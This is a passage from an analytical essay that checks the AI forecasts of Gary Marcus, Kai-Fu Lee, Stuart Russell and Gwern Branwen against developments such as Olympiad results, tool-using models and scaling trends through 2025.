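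The same weakness turned up in 2026 in a newer kind of network, the vision-language-action model, which controls robots. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, describes a February 2026 paper by Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. They compared two such models with a hybrid that used a network to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to choose moves. These were the success rates:

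| Version of the puzzle | Hybrid | Purely neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95 percent | 34 percent for the better one |
| Four blocks, new to the hybrid | 78 percent | neither completed it |

The hybrid also used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy. But Duggan and colleagues had built it for this purpose, as Marcus acknowledges, and the Tower of Hanoi is close to an ideal case for a planner. The result is good evidence that the failure still existed in 2026, and much weaker evidence about which design would do better in an unfamiliar kitchen.

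Marcus's complaint has held up best on hallucination, in which a model states made-up things as facts. He had warned in a 2001 book that networks without database-like records of individuals would overgeneralize in this way. At the start of 2025 he predicted, with high confidence, that hallucinations, reasoning errors and general unreliability would continue all year, and nothing in 2025 gave him a reason to withdraw that prediction. In July he noted that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor, o1. This is awkward for him too, because he was citing o3 as a successful hybrid, and access to a programming language evidently doesn't stop a model from inventing facts.

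In 2024 he also made the complaint in a stronger form, writing that language models "literally can't sanity-check their own work". That claim has not held up, though it would have been correct to say that they can't do it dependably. A year later, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* described a tendency in Grok 4 to catch some, but not all, of its own mistakes.

Marcus thought unreliability would also make generative AI fail commercially. In July 2024 he expected the generative AI bubble to begin to burst within twelve months. By January 2025, after OpenAI had raised money at a valuation of more than $150 billion, he admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors". People will evidently pay for a system they can't fully trust, and they may be right to if checking its work takes less effort than doing the work. Robust AI is a separate goal from commercial success,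 and no model had reached it by the end of 2025.

### Olympiad mathematics with and without symbols

Mathematics provides an unusually clean test of whether AI needs hybrids, because hybrid and non-hybrid systems attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad a year apart. The Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students, has six problems worth seven points each, for a maximum score of 42.

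Google DeepMind announced AlphaGeometry, which combines a symbolic engine with a language model, in January 2024. The engine deduces everything it can from the facts given in a geometry problem. If that doesn't reach the goal, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again. Many geometry proofs depend on one clever extra point or line, and there is no rule for where to put it, so it makes sense to leave that choice to a network. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of a set of 30 past Olympiad problems.

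That July the company tried two systems on the new Olympiad. AlphaGeometry 2 had a language model trained on roughly ten times as much artificially generated material as its predecessor's. AlphaProof handled algebra and number theory, using a language model to guide its search for a proof. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so the language model could make wrong guesses without those errors being accepted as part of a proof.

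Marcus called this one of the few AI reports he had liked all year. He also called it a kind of cheat that people had translated the problems into formal language before the systems started. This reminded him of CYC, whose staff had done the same for *Romeo and Juliet*.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results, and this time the models read the problems as the students did and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

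| Systems | Olympiad | How they worked | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2024 | formal language, after people translated the problems | 4 of 6 | 28 (silver) |
| Gemini Deep Think (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | natural language | 5 of 6 | 35 (gold) |
| Experimental model (OpenAI) | 2025 | natural language, without tools | 5 of 6 | 35 (gold) |

The natural-language system reached gold without the translators Marcus had objected to and without the formal proof system. For Olympiad problems, at least, a separate symbolic part was useful but not necessary. That result matters more than the seven-point difference, which isn't an exact measure of progress because the two contests had different problems.

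Symbols could still have played a part in training these models. The companies published little about how they had trained them, and Marcus suspects that most modern models learn partly from examples generated by symbolic rules. He says that the Chinese company DeepSeek has acknowledged doing this. Giving up Lean also made the proofs harder to check, because a computer can check a Lean proof but a competent mathematician has to read one written in prose. Anyone who cares about reliability as much as Marcus does might therefore prefer AlphaProof's silver-medal result to either of the gold-medal ones.

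A passage in the 2020 paper makes the claim about hybrids harder to refute than it looks. Marcus allowed that engineers might build a network that manipulates symbols internally without intending to or noticing. Researchers would have to look inside the network to see whether its parts correspond to variables, their values and operations on them. He wrote that the network's success would be a victory for symbols as well if they did, and a defeat for symbols if none did. His "strong bet" was that any robust system would have some mechanism for attaching values to variables. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had debated him in December 2019, bet that deep learning would achieve something like symbolic computation on a very different basis.

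The Olympiad results fit Bengio's bet at least as well as Marcus's, and no score can decide between the two. "AI needs hybrids" could mean that AI needs a separate symbolic component, and the 2025 systems are counterexamples to that for this one kind of task. It could also mean that something inside the network has to behave like a variable. That version is compatible with either a gold medal or a failure, so scientists can test it only by examining the network.

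### Is a model that runs programs a hybrid?

By July 2025 Marcus was arguing that the AI companies had adopted his idea without admitting it. His main evidence was the code interpreter, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. The language model writes a short program, usually in Python, and an ordinary computer runs it and returns the result to the model. Marcus tried this on crosswords. When ChatGPT, as far as he could tell, used no code, it filled a grid and reported that 4 down was REACT, though the letters spelled RCRCT. With code, o3 produced a correct grid faster than he could have made one by hand.

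Then xAI launched Grok 4, which scored 25.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 38.6 percent with them. A version called Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several AI agents, reached 44.4 percent. Marcus called xAI's chart of these results one of the most vindicating things he had ever seen. He thought it showed that scores without tools were leveling off as training grew, and that symbolic tools raised scores dramatically.

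The chart is weaker evidence than that. According to Scientific American, the tools included web searches as well as code, and looking up an answer is not in itself reasoning with symbols. The published scores don't show how many of the 13 extra points came from each. Grok 4 Heavy scored higher still, but it ran several agents at once, which also means more neural computation. Marcus also cited a mathematics competition where tools had helped, but Epoch AI objected that xAI should not have included a Python setting for two of the competitions in its charts, the AIME and the HMMT, because contestants are supposed to work by hand. Marcus also remarked that the units on one axis of the exam chart were unclear, which makes it harder to infer diminishing returns from the chart.

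In April 2026, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that this advance was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Its source code had leaked, and he found a 3,167-line file in it, much of which was one huge set of IF-THEN rules with 486 branch points. He recognized this as classical symbolic AI and concluded that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic."

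*A Technical Analysis for AI/ML Practitioners* describes Claude Code more simply. The model outputs a request for a tool, a program runs the tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model replies without requesting one. The model selects each step, and the surrounding software carries it out. Nearly all commercial software contains long lists of IF-THEN rules, so finding one in Claude Code doesn't show that the rules are the source of its skill. Showing that would require testing the same rules with a weaker model, and the same model with much simpler rules, to see which change reduced performance more. Marcus offers no such comparison.

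Others agree with Marcus that such systems can be called "neurosymbolic". The machine-learning researcher François Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, says that a language model with a code interpreter is obviously neurosymbolic. *Neurosymbolic AI*, Szeider's (2026) lecture slides on connecting language models to logic solvers, includes systems in which the model decides when to call the solver. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, a survey by Belle and Marcus, defines the field as any integration of neural networks with symbolic reasoning, which is broad enough to cover these systems.

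Two prominent critics of hybrids seem to be objecting to something other than tool use. According to Scientific American, Rich Sutton thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But a model that writes its own solution to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't need a handcrafted one. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, objected that logical reasoning doesn't fit with the way networks learn. Training makes small adjustments by following a gradual slope, and a program that jumps from one branch to another doesn't provide one. A code interpreter avoids this difficulty, because training only has to adjust the network that writes the program. Tool use may therefore be a form of hybrid that Sutton and LeCun could accept, in which case its success is weak evidence that Marcus was right and they were wrong.

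### The later claims beside the 2020 text

Marcus's definition of a hybrid was already broad in 2020, so he did not widen it to fit later evidence. He counted Google Search, AlphaGo, which combines neural networks with a search through possible moves, and a robot hand that OpenAI had trained to solve a Rubik's Cube. In the robot hand's case, a conventional algorithm worked out the solution and the network only had to turn the cube. A language model that writes and runs its own Python is, if anything, more closely integrated than that. Marcus also predicted that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had done without symbolic tools for so long. By 2025 leading models were using such tools, so he was right about the practice, but Sutton, for one, did not share the reaction he predicted.

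But a definition wide enough to include the robot hand makes the prediction weak. If the claim is only that networks will work better with access to ordinary software, most people who expected scaling to succeed could accept it.

The other three steps set the 2020 proposal apart, and Marcus acknowledges that little had happened on them. In July 2025 he wrote that explicit cognitive models remained "very much underexplored", and he agreed with the AI developer Peter Voss that AI needed far closer integration than a bolted-on interpreter provides. In April 2026 he said that the first of his four steps had come to pass and that the other three would in time, so by his own account the systems that vindicated him lacked the cognitive models he had called most central.

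So either o3 and Claude Code still resemble GPT-2, as Marcus said systems without internal models always would, or the central claim of his paper was wrong. He can defend the resemblance if it means only that people can't fully rely on any of these systems, and he does say that Claude Code makes plenty of mistakes. But it is strange to say that the biggest advance since the language model resembles GPT-2, which couldn't keep track of a bag of laundry.

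His practical advice has fared worst. Marcus wrote in 2020 that every moment spent on improving massive word-prediction models might be better spent on cognitive models. He said he didn't want to abandon deep learning, but he clearly gave cognitive models priority. The companies instead gave priority to word-prediction models, and that work produced the neural half of every language-model hybrid he now praises. A code interpreter is useful only to a model that can write code, which GPT-2 would have done poorly.

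Marcus's belief that bigger networks would not by themselves bring adult-level reliability was still consistent with the evidence at the end of 2025, but his belief that progress required a turn away from word prediction was not. He was partly right about the mechanism, since symbolic tools did improve results on some tasks. However, they did so as aids to a large pretrained model and did not supply the knowledge and world models he had specified.

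In an interview with Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*, Marcus described a challenge he first proposed in 2014, in which an AI system watches a new film, builds a model of what is going on, and explains why a character did something or why a line is funny. He said language models might get this "sort of right some of the time", but nowhere near as reliably as an average person. If a network with no explicit cognitive model passed this test on films it had never seen, that would weaken his claim about structure far more than any Olympiad medal has.

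## Kai-Fu Lee: stories set in 2041 and the breakthroughs they leave out

Kai-Fu Lee thought the deep learning of 2021 was already good enough to change almost every industry, and that only general intelligence would need new ideas. He had worked on AI since the 1980s and ran Google's business in China before he became a technology investor. He wrote *AI 2041* (September 2021) with Chen Qiufan, a science-fiction writer who once worked with him at Google. The book contains ten stories from around the world, each followed by an essay in which Lee explains the technology.

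Lee first drew up a "technology map" estimating when each technology would mature, how long it would take to collect the data and how easily companies could build products. Chen then invented the characters and plots. So only the technology in the stories is Lee's forecast. In the opening story, a company scans ancient Indian palm leaves in 2025 and uses AI to produce a virtual fortune-telling leaf for every person on Earth. The fact that no company did this doesn't count against Lee's forecast.

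Lee wrote that the stories rest on technologies with a "greater than 80-percent likelihood" of arriving by 2041, though he might have overestimated or underestimated some. If that estimate is right, nearly one in five of the technologies could still fail to arrive by then.

Lee felt this confident because he mostly left out anything that needed a fundamental discovery. He estimated that AI had reached less than 10 percent of industries, so spreading existing methods would have a profound effect even with "few or no breakthroughs". *What will A.I. make possible by 2041?* (Kahn and Vanian, 2021) lists some of his predictions: doctors would often just approve the software's diagnosis, AI would do most of the trading in stocks and commodities, and driverless cars would be common in most advanced cities.

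Lee did not expect AGI by 2041. In a passage that Goodreads' *AI 2041 Quotes* reproduces, he defines it as matching human intelligence in every way. He names six things that researchers had made little progress on or did not understand: creativity, strategic thinking, reasoning, counterfactual thinking (working out what would have happened if something had been different), emotions and consciousness. He thought these would probably take "a dozen more breakthroughs like deep learning". The field had produced one such breakthrough in over sixty years, so he considered a dozen in twenty years unlikely.

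Broad scaling is therefore enough for nearly everything in the stories, and Lee needs the new-paradigm premise only for what he left out.

### What he expected from language models

Lee understood that GPT-3 mattered because it learned from raw, unlabeled text. Earlier deep learning usually needed people to label each example, such as a picture of a dog, which limited how much data a network could learn from. In *How AI Will Advance In The Next Two Decades*, Gardels asked Lee about the objection that such programs understand nothing. Lee replied that they had mastered some notion of context, though not in the way people do. He said a program could read the last chapter of a book and answer a question about something that had happened earlier. Much of the time its answer would be as good as his own or better, but sometimes it would be nonsense.

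Lee expected many improvements over the next twenty or thirty years, partly from more data and computing power. In *How AI Will Completely Change the Way We Live*, Lee (2021) expected that by 2041 AI would search and compile information for lawyers, journalists and analysts, and teach children at their own pace. People would still supply the creativity and strategy. According to Principus' *Kai-Fu Lee*, a reader's notes on the book, Lee thought GPT-3 was weak in causal reasoning, abstract thinking, explanation, common sense and intentional creativity.

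He also told Gardels that AI might never reach true general intelligence unless researchers found a way to make it smarter that went beyond adding data and computing power. This is his clearest statement against strict scaling, but it doesn't contradict broad scaling, because a better architecture or training method would also meet his condition.

Lee's worst technical mistake was to treat a narrow domain as a requirement for deep learning. He wrote that it works well only with massive amounts of relevant data, a concrete goal to optimize and a narrow domain. GPT-3, which he described in the same book, had already weakened the last condition. It was trained on a concrete goal, predicting the next token, but the text covered almost every subject, and one model could then translate, answer questions and write stories.

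### Three claims at the end of 2025

Lee's claim about language software came true early. He wrote in 2021 that a platform evolved from GPT-3 could lead "tens of thousands of smart developers" to create amazing apps. OpenAI released ChatGPT fourteen months after the book came out, and by the summer of 2023 Lee could point to thousands of new consumer applications built on such models. He deserves less credit than for a flat prediction, because he wrote only that this "could" happen, but he named the right kind of system and result.

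Lee was also right about forged video, but partly wrong about how it would be made. He expected that anyone would be able to fake anything digital, including security footage and courtroom evidence. He described generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. By mid-2023 start-ups were generating convincing images and videos quickly, but in Shine's *Tomorrow is today*, Chen notes that diffusion models had replaced GANs. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from damaged pictures, and can then make a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Its design differs from a GAN's, but it is still a neural network trained on a great deal of data, so it fits Lee's general premise.

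According to the notes on Principus, Lee expected experiments around 2030 with cars that could drive anywhere without a human driver, and general deployment by 2040. At the end of 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities, but only inside areas their operators had prepared for. This is consistent with his forecast but doesn't yet confirm it.

Chen said that he and Lee now found their predictions too conservative and thought they would come true in less than twenty years. This is fair for language and video, but less clearly so for robots and medicine, where Lee had given good reasons to expect delay, such as the difficulty of dexterous movement and the legal risk of letting software treat patients.

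### Counting breakthroughs

At a rate of one every sixty years, a dozen breakthroughs would take 720 years. This argument requires a way to count past breakthroughs and a reason to think that AGI needs a dozen more. In the book, Lee counts one breakthrough in over sixty years and expects AGI to take a dozen more. In an interview the week before publication, Kahn and Vanian report, he said that AGI would take dozens and that there had been one in thirty years. Both versions rule out AGI by 2041, but neither looks like the result of a careful count.

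Lee did not count applications of an earlier breakthrough as new breakthroughs. According to Quartz's *AI has had just one breakthrough, says Kai-Fu Lee*, he said in October 2018 that AI's only breakthrough was deep learning, which he dated to an image-recognition contest in 2012. Programs that beat people at Go or diagnosed cancer were "mere applications" of it. This is a reasonable way to separate big ideas from small ones, but it makes breakthroughs rare by definition, because almost anything built from neural networks counts as an application of deep learning.

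Lee's treatment of the transformer shows how unstable his rule for counting breakthroughs was. His 2021 book discussed the transformer but didn't count it as a breakthrough. In the foreword he wrote for the paperback in 2023, he called it one and dated a new era, "AI 2.0", from it. In a later interview he named deep learning and the transformer as the two big developments of recent years. The 2017 invention was the same, but people had since seen what they could build with it. Any count of recent breakthroughs may be too low, because nobody yet knows which recent papers will matter.

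Adding this invention doubles the count to two breakthroughs between 2012 and 2021, or about one every four and a half years. At that rate, there would be four or five more by 2041, and a dozen would still take until the 2070s. If AGI needed only four, the same argument would make it likely by Lee's deadline.

Even Lee's one agreed example of a breakthrough, deep learning, fits his argument poorly. He wrote that it had been invented many years earlier but had lacked the computing power and data to show what it could do. In the 1980s, researchers were already discussing the type of network now used for images. The 2012 advance was largely an old idea beginning to work at a larger scale, which a scaling writer would expect to happen again. Some of the dozen missing breakthroughs might already be in old papers, also lacking computing power and data, and the past rate of invention is no guide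 to how soon those will start to work.

Lee never explained the number twelve. He didn't say which breakthrough would supply which ability, or why one method couldn't supply several. It is also unclear why a machine would need consciousness to do a person's work, though matching people in every way would require it.

Of the abilities on Lee's list, reasoning has been tested best. Under his 2018 rule, the language models that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were applications of deep learning, so reasoning had improved enormously without a new breakthrough. He could instead count the training of reasoning models as a breakthrough, but then breakthroughs were arriving much faster than one in sixty years. More plausibly, he could reply that Olympiad problems are a small part of human reasoning. That would defend his forecast about AGI, which may well turn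 out to be right, but not his argument from the rate of breakthroughs.

### Russell's list of missing advances

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a more testable argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He too thought human-level AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, but he said what they were. This is how his four main ones stood at the end of 2025:

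| Missing advance | Had systems shown it? | Where the progress came from |
|---|---|---|
| Language and common sense | largely, with odd lapses | pretraining on text |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | only in part | pretraining supplied existing knowledge |
| Discovering useful high-level actions | only in part | language models with further training and tools |
| Managing one's own mental activity | to a considerable degree | reinforcement learning on language models |

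Russell wanted machines that could understand language well enough to learn from what people have written. By 2025 they could discuss nearly any textbook, and this progress came from training on more text, without a separate theory of meaning or common sense. Their common sense still failed in ways a person's wouldn't, as the altered riddles Marcus collected show.

Cumulative learning is the best remaining argument that AI still needs a new idea. A scientist can use a discovery the next day and build on it for years. A standard language model can keep notes and reread them, but its parameters stay fixed after training, so the network itself learns nothing from its work until its developers train it again. Pretraining gives a model a huge and very useful stock of concepts that people accumulated, but having those concepts is different from being able to accumulate new ones.

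Russell pointed out that nobody plans a long project as a series of finger movements. People plan in larger units, such as writing an application or booking a flight, and they invent new units when the old ones don't help. A programming assistant like Claude Code can divide a job into steps and carry them out, so it plans on more than one level. But most of those steps already have names in the text the model learned from. It is much less clear that a 2025 system could invent a useful new kind of action in a field where nobody had written any down.

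Managing mental activity means choosing which thoughts are worth pursuing. A reasoning model can spend longer on a hard problem, and it can abandon a method that isn't working and try another. Developers got this behaviour by rewarding language models for correct answers, but the models could still waste a lot of effort on a bad approach.

Russell was therefore right about what AI lacked in 2019, but probably too quick to assume that each gap needed a conceptual advance. The progress on his list fits broad scaling better than strict scaling, because in two of the four rows it depended on training beyond text prediction.

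Unlike Lee, he also did not use the rate of past breakthroughs to predict when future ones would arrive. As a warning, he cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A forecast based on the number of earlier breakthroughs of that kind would have predicted none, because there had been none.

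### What Lee and Russell said after 2022

In May 2020, the month OpenAI announced GPT-3, Lee told Project Syndicate that there were no known algorithms for AGI and no clear engineering route to it. Three years later, he wrote in the new foreword that the pace of progress had compelled him to found a start-up, 01.AI, which develops language models and business software that uses them. He contrasted the old AI, which used a separate model for each narrow domain, with a single model that could do a broad range of tasks. This corrected the rule about narrow domains in the book's essays, but he still maintained that AGI had not arrived.

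By February 2024, Lee sounded much more like the writers who emphasized scaling. He told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that training a model to predict the next word of all the world's text had "forced AI to build up its own intelligence".

His definition of AGI also became easier to meet. In 2021 it included emotions and consciousness, and he called the obsession with AGI narcissistic. A later newsletter, *Kai-Fu Lee Says 2026 Will Be the Year of AI Agents*, quotes him defining it as AI that does 90 percent of tasks better than 90 percent of people. A system could meet that definition without feelings, so if Lee announces that AGI has arrived, that won't by itself show that his 2021 forecast was wrong.

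He also now had a commercial reason to be optimistic. Caixin's *Kai-Fu Lee Says AI Will Soon Reshape Corporate Reporting and Management* (2026) reports his view that companies that fail to adapt risk becoming obsolete within three years, and notes that his company, 01.AI, was aggressively pursuing this market. His view of human relationships changed less. He still said that AI could never replace the trust and care between people, in a talk he gave as head of 01.AI that was published by PKU BiMBA, a business school at Peking University.

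Russell's public statements after 2022 were mostly about risk. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. His concern had become more urgent, but he did not withdraw his list. In talks that year he described language models as one piece of the puzzle of general intelligence, with other pieces still missing.

In December 2025 Lee said he was surprised at how far scaling transformers and reinforcement learning had gone, and he expected AI to make Nobel-worthy discoveries within three or four years. But he also kept some of his old premise, advising doctoral students either to work with a company that could give them enough computing power or to invent the next breakthrough beyond the transformer.

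## Gwern Branwen: the scaling hypothesis of 2020

The progress that surprised Lee in 2025 fits an argument Gwern Branwen made five years earlier. Branwen, a pseudonymous online essayist, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020 and kept adding to it that year. He thought GPT-3 was the strongest evidence so far for the old and unpopular idea that simple networks become intelligent when they are large enough and have enough varied experience.

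### What GPT-3 showed him

Branwen had expected GPT-3 to have about 100 billion parameters, but it had 175 billion. He had seen signs in several large models from other groups that the returns from size were starting to shrink, and that it might be hard to justify going further. But GPT-3 went well past that point and its error kept falling at the predicted rate.

He was more impressed by a skill that OpenAI had neither designed nor trained the model to have. A user could type a few English sentences with their French translations, add a new English sentence, and GPT-3 would translate it. Its parameters did not change, so it was learning the task from the examples in the prompt. In the same way, it could do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test. Branwen called this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

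Branwen was at first skeptical of scaling. When he became interested in AI in 2004, forecasts based on the growth of computing power looked to him like numerology.

### Why size would force a network to learn

Branwen used the phrase "blessings of scale" to mean that deep learning often works better when the network, the data and the problem all get bigger. In most research, by contrast, a method that works on a small case breaks down on a large one. One of his examples was training networks to play video games with many different levels. A network that practiced on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, but one that practiced on thousands began to do well on levels it had never seen.

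He explained this as a competition among the enormous number of partial solutions that a large network can hold at once, with training favoring the ones that predict best. For example, the network can store the answers to tens of thousands of additions in less space than a general method for adding would need, so early in training it memorizes them. But the internet contains far too many sums to memorize. As the network sees more examples, the stored table has to grow and still misses new sums, until the general method becomes the more compact way to predict the next digit. Branwen thought the network might then switch quite suddenly, and that the simplest predictor of sums inside it "just is arithmetic".

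This is why the argument depends on both size and variety. Branwen explained meta-learning in the same way. Internet text contains so many slightly different tasks that learning each one separately is harder than learning to pick up a task from its context. He guessed that GPT-2 had been too small for this, or had not been trained for long enough.

Branwen extended the argument to human-level performance. People can predict English text with an error of about 0.7 bits per character, and he estimated that the models' error was more than 0.4 bits higher. He argued that this gap contains everything the models don't understand, such as that ice cream in a freezer freezes rather than melts, or what a dozen scheming dinner guests believe about one another.

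Branwen had never found this argument convincing by itself. It shows that a perfect predictor of text would have to understand a great deal, but not that anyone could train one. There might not be enough text in the world, the network might have to be impossibly large, or it might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because the gains had continued in practice, at a cost of a few million dollars.

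Later experiments lend his explanation some support. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) cites research on language models that play the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and it influenced the network's moves. So a network that learns to predict sequences can sometimes develop something like a model of what produces them.

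Branwen's argument has held up less well for arithmetic, his own example. Marcus reported in 2024 that accuracy fell sharply between multiplying four-digit and six-digit numbers. A network that had learned the general method shouldn't show so large a drop. Branwen attributed GPT-3's mistakes to the awkward chunks in which it reads numbers, and noted that adding commas markedly improved its five-digit addition. Chunking may explain some of the later mistakes too. But by 2024, several generations of models later, the sudden switch had evidently not happened for long multiplication.

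### The strong hypothesis and DeepMind's weaker one

Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size and for almost any task, more capable networks are just bigger versions of less capable ones, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. He doubted that even the transformer was essential, and thought that recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, would probably have worked too, but at a higher cost.

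Branwen called DeepMind's plan to build AGI piece by piece a "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, size would help once researchers had found the right algorithm for each piece, and a machine with a rat's general intelligence would then only need to be made larger to reach a person's. Until then, computing power would mostly help researchers search for algorithms. This differs from broad scaling because most of the pieces did not exist yet.

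The strong view has done better. Branwen describes DeepMind's change of direction in a note he later added to a follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (Branwen, 2022). After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory, and told it to concentrate on Gemini, a language model that could compete with ChatGPT. DeepMind went from trying to build a brain piece by piece to building the kind of model OpenAI had bet on. But size alone didn't produce the models that followed GPT-3. Developers also retrained them, as Ouyang and colleagues had done with InstructGPT, so the pure form of the strong hypothesis left out something important.

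### Moravec's forecast of cheap hardware

Branwen took his timing from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who had linked progress in AI to the price of computers. In 1998 Moravec wrote that research on intelligent machines had stalled for thirty of its first fifty years because the hardware was too weak, and that the next fifty would go much faster. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough long before AI researchers could use them, since their owners would prefer to run physics simulations. AI would have to wait until a workstation costing about $1,000 was fast enough. By Branwen's account, that meant machines would be somewhere between a lizard and a mouse in the 2010s and would rival humans in the 2020s.

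Branwen thought history had followed this closely. People usually date the deep-learning revolution to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that a graduate student trained on two graphics cards costing about $500 each. Branwen also cited the computer scientist Peter Norvig, who tried neural networks as a student in about 1981. Norvig's network ran overnight and another day without finding a solution, so he and his friends went back to programs based on knowledge people had written down. Branwen estimated that a 2020 graphics processor could have done all of the network's work in less than a millisecond.

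Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. He had estimated the human brain's computing power at roughly 100 trillion operations per second, and by 2022 a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,000 could do nearly that many. But cheap workstations don't explain GPT-3, which by Branwen's estimate cost about $5 million to train. By 2020 a company was willing to pay for far more hardware than Moravec had thought AI researchers would get. His forecast therefore explains when deep learning took off better than how it grew afterward.

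Branwen concluded that all this had been easy to predict "if you listened to the right people". In 1998, though, nobody knew which people those were, and other confident forecasters from that time have not been celebrated since. He also said that mainstream AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens. Alexander partly defends them in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 352 experts surveyed in 2016 anticipated the coming advances fairly well, although a later survey casts some doubt on their success.

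### The predictions

Branwen committed himself on several points that can be checked:

| Branwen's claim in 2020 | At the end of 2025 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful | companies had built them, mostly in a form he didn't consider comparable with GPT-3 | partly right |
| The WinoGrande test would fall by about ten trillion parameters | GPT-4 had come fairly close to human scores in 2023 | roughly right |
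| Prediction error would keep falling smoothly | it had, as far as published results go | right so far |
| Few organizations would change course | most large AI laboratories had | wrong |
| GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race | a race had followed, though ChatGPT set it off | mostly wrong |

Branwen thought that a training budget of perhaps $10 million to $100 million would be enough for models with trillions of parameters. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin write that parameter counts did climb that high while the scaling trends continued. However, the large models whose designs are public mostly use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many small sub-networks. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one token. Branwen had written in 2020 that such counts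 shouldn't be compared with GPT-3's, because GPT-3 uses every parameter for every token. By that standard, his prediction did less well than the raw counts suggest.

WinoGrande tests common sense with short sentences that are ambiguous to a machine but not to a person. In a famous example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine has to say what "it" refers to. GPT-3 got about 78 percent right and GPT-4 about 88 percent, while people get about 94 percent. Branwen had made his estimate by looking at graphs and didn't say what score would count as the test falling, so the most precise verdict possible is "roughly right". GPT-4 reached its score before any company had announced a model that used ten trillion parameters on every token. Branwen also accused critics such as Marcus of preparing excuses for why tests like this one don't really measure common sense.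 The critics turned out to have a point, since ChatGPT was still failing altered riddles in 2024.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite evidence of smooth curves for models ranging from a few billion parameters up to GPT-4. Branwen had calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's computing power would reduce the error from 1.73 to about 1.24. That exact figure is hard to check because the error depends on the text used to measure it and companies rarely publish such curves for their best models.

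Branwen seems to have been mistaken when he wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's error, from about 3.3 to 1.73. He appears to have measured GPT-2's error in bits and GPT-3's in nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In nats, GPT-2's error was about 2.3, so the drop was about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because a smaller improvement in prediction brought the new abilities.

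In a note, Branwen extended the scaling curve to human level, an extrapolation he called irresponsible. GPT-3's error seemed to be about twice a person's, and closing the gap would take about 2.2 million times as much computing power. The largest training runs would reach that amount in 2027 if they kept doubling every 3.4 months, though he added that most people expected the trend to break. He also extrapolated from the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, which put the price of that computing power at about $1 billion in 2038.

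By the end of 2025 no company had trained a model with a hundredth of that computing power, yet language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a problem for his claim that the last bits of error contain most of what people call intelligence. Either those bits matter less for difficult reasoning than he believed, or models can learn the same things through another kind of training.

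Branwen was most clearly wrong about OpenAI's rivals, which he thought had the money, computers and staff to copy GPT-3 but not the conviction. For a while he seemed to be right. In October 2020, five months after GPT-3 was announced, he noted that nobody else had built a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters. By the end of 2024, however, more than ten companies had models at about GPT-4's level, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a "giant data center buildout" over the past few years. The mistake was lucky for him, because much less money would have gone into testing the rest of his argument if nobody had followed OpenAI.

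In a note of October 2025, he answered "Roughly, yes" to his earlier question about the same race. He had asked whether people would soon be calmly discussing a transformer 100 times the size of GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and images, and used as the core of a reinforcement-learning agent that practiced thousands of tasks such as coding. Models that handle images and learn to code by reinforcement learning have since arrived, but no one has announced a network that uses 17.5 trillion parameters on every token. He can't claim this as a successful forecast, because he posed it as a question and thought a race unlikely.

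### The follow-up of May 2022

*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* came out after 2021, so its predictions earn no credit here as forecasts. It is useful because Branwen later added notes in brackets that mark how they turned out. (Readers who want a second opinion will find a link to a third-party evaluation from October 2024 at the top.)

By May 2022 DeepMind, Google Brain and Facebook were all building large language models, and Branwen acknowledged how much had changed. But he expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly, and thought they would use them only in the background, for jobs such as ranking search results. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its larger rivals hurried to release chatbots of their own. Branwen calls this his most important wrong prediction but doesn't feel bad about it, because he thinks nobody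 can foresee that kind of shock. That is a fair defense of missing the date, but he had now twice assumed that big companies would stay cautious after a competitor showed them what was possible.

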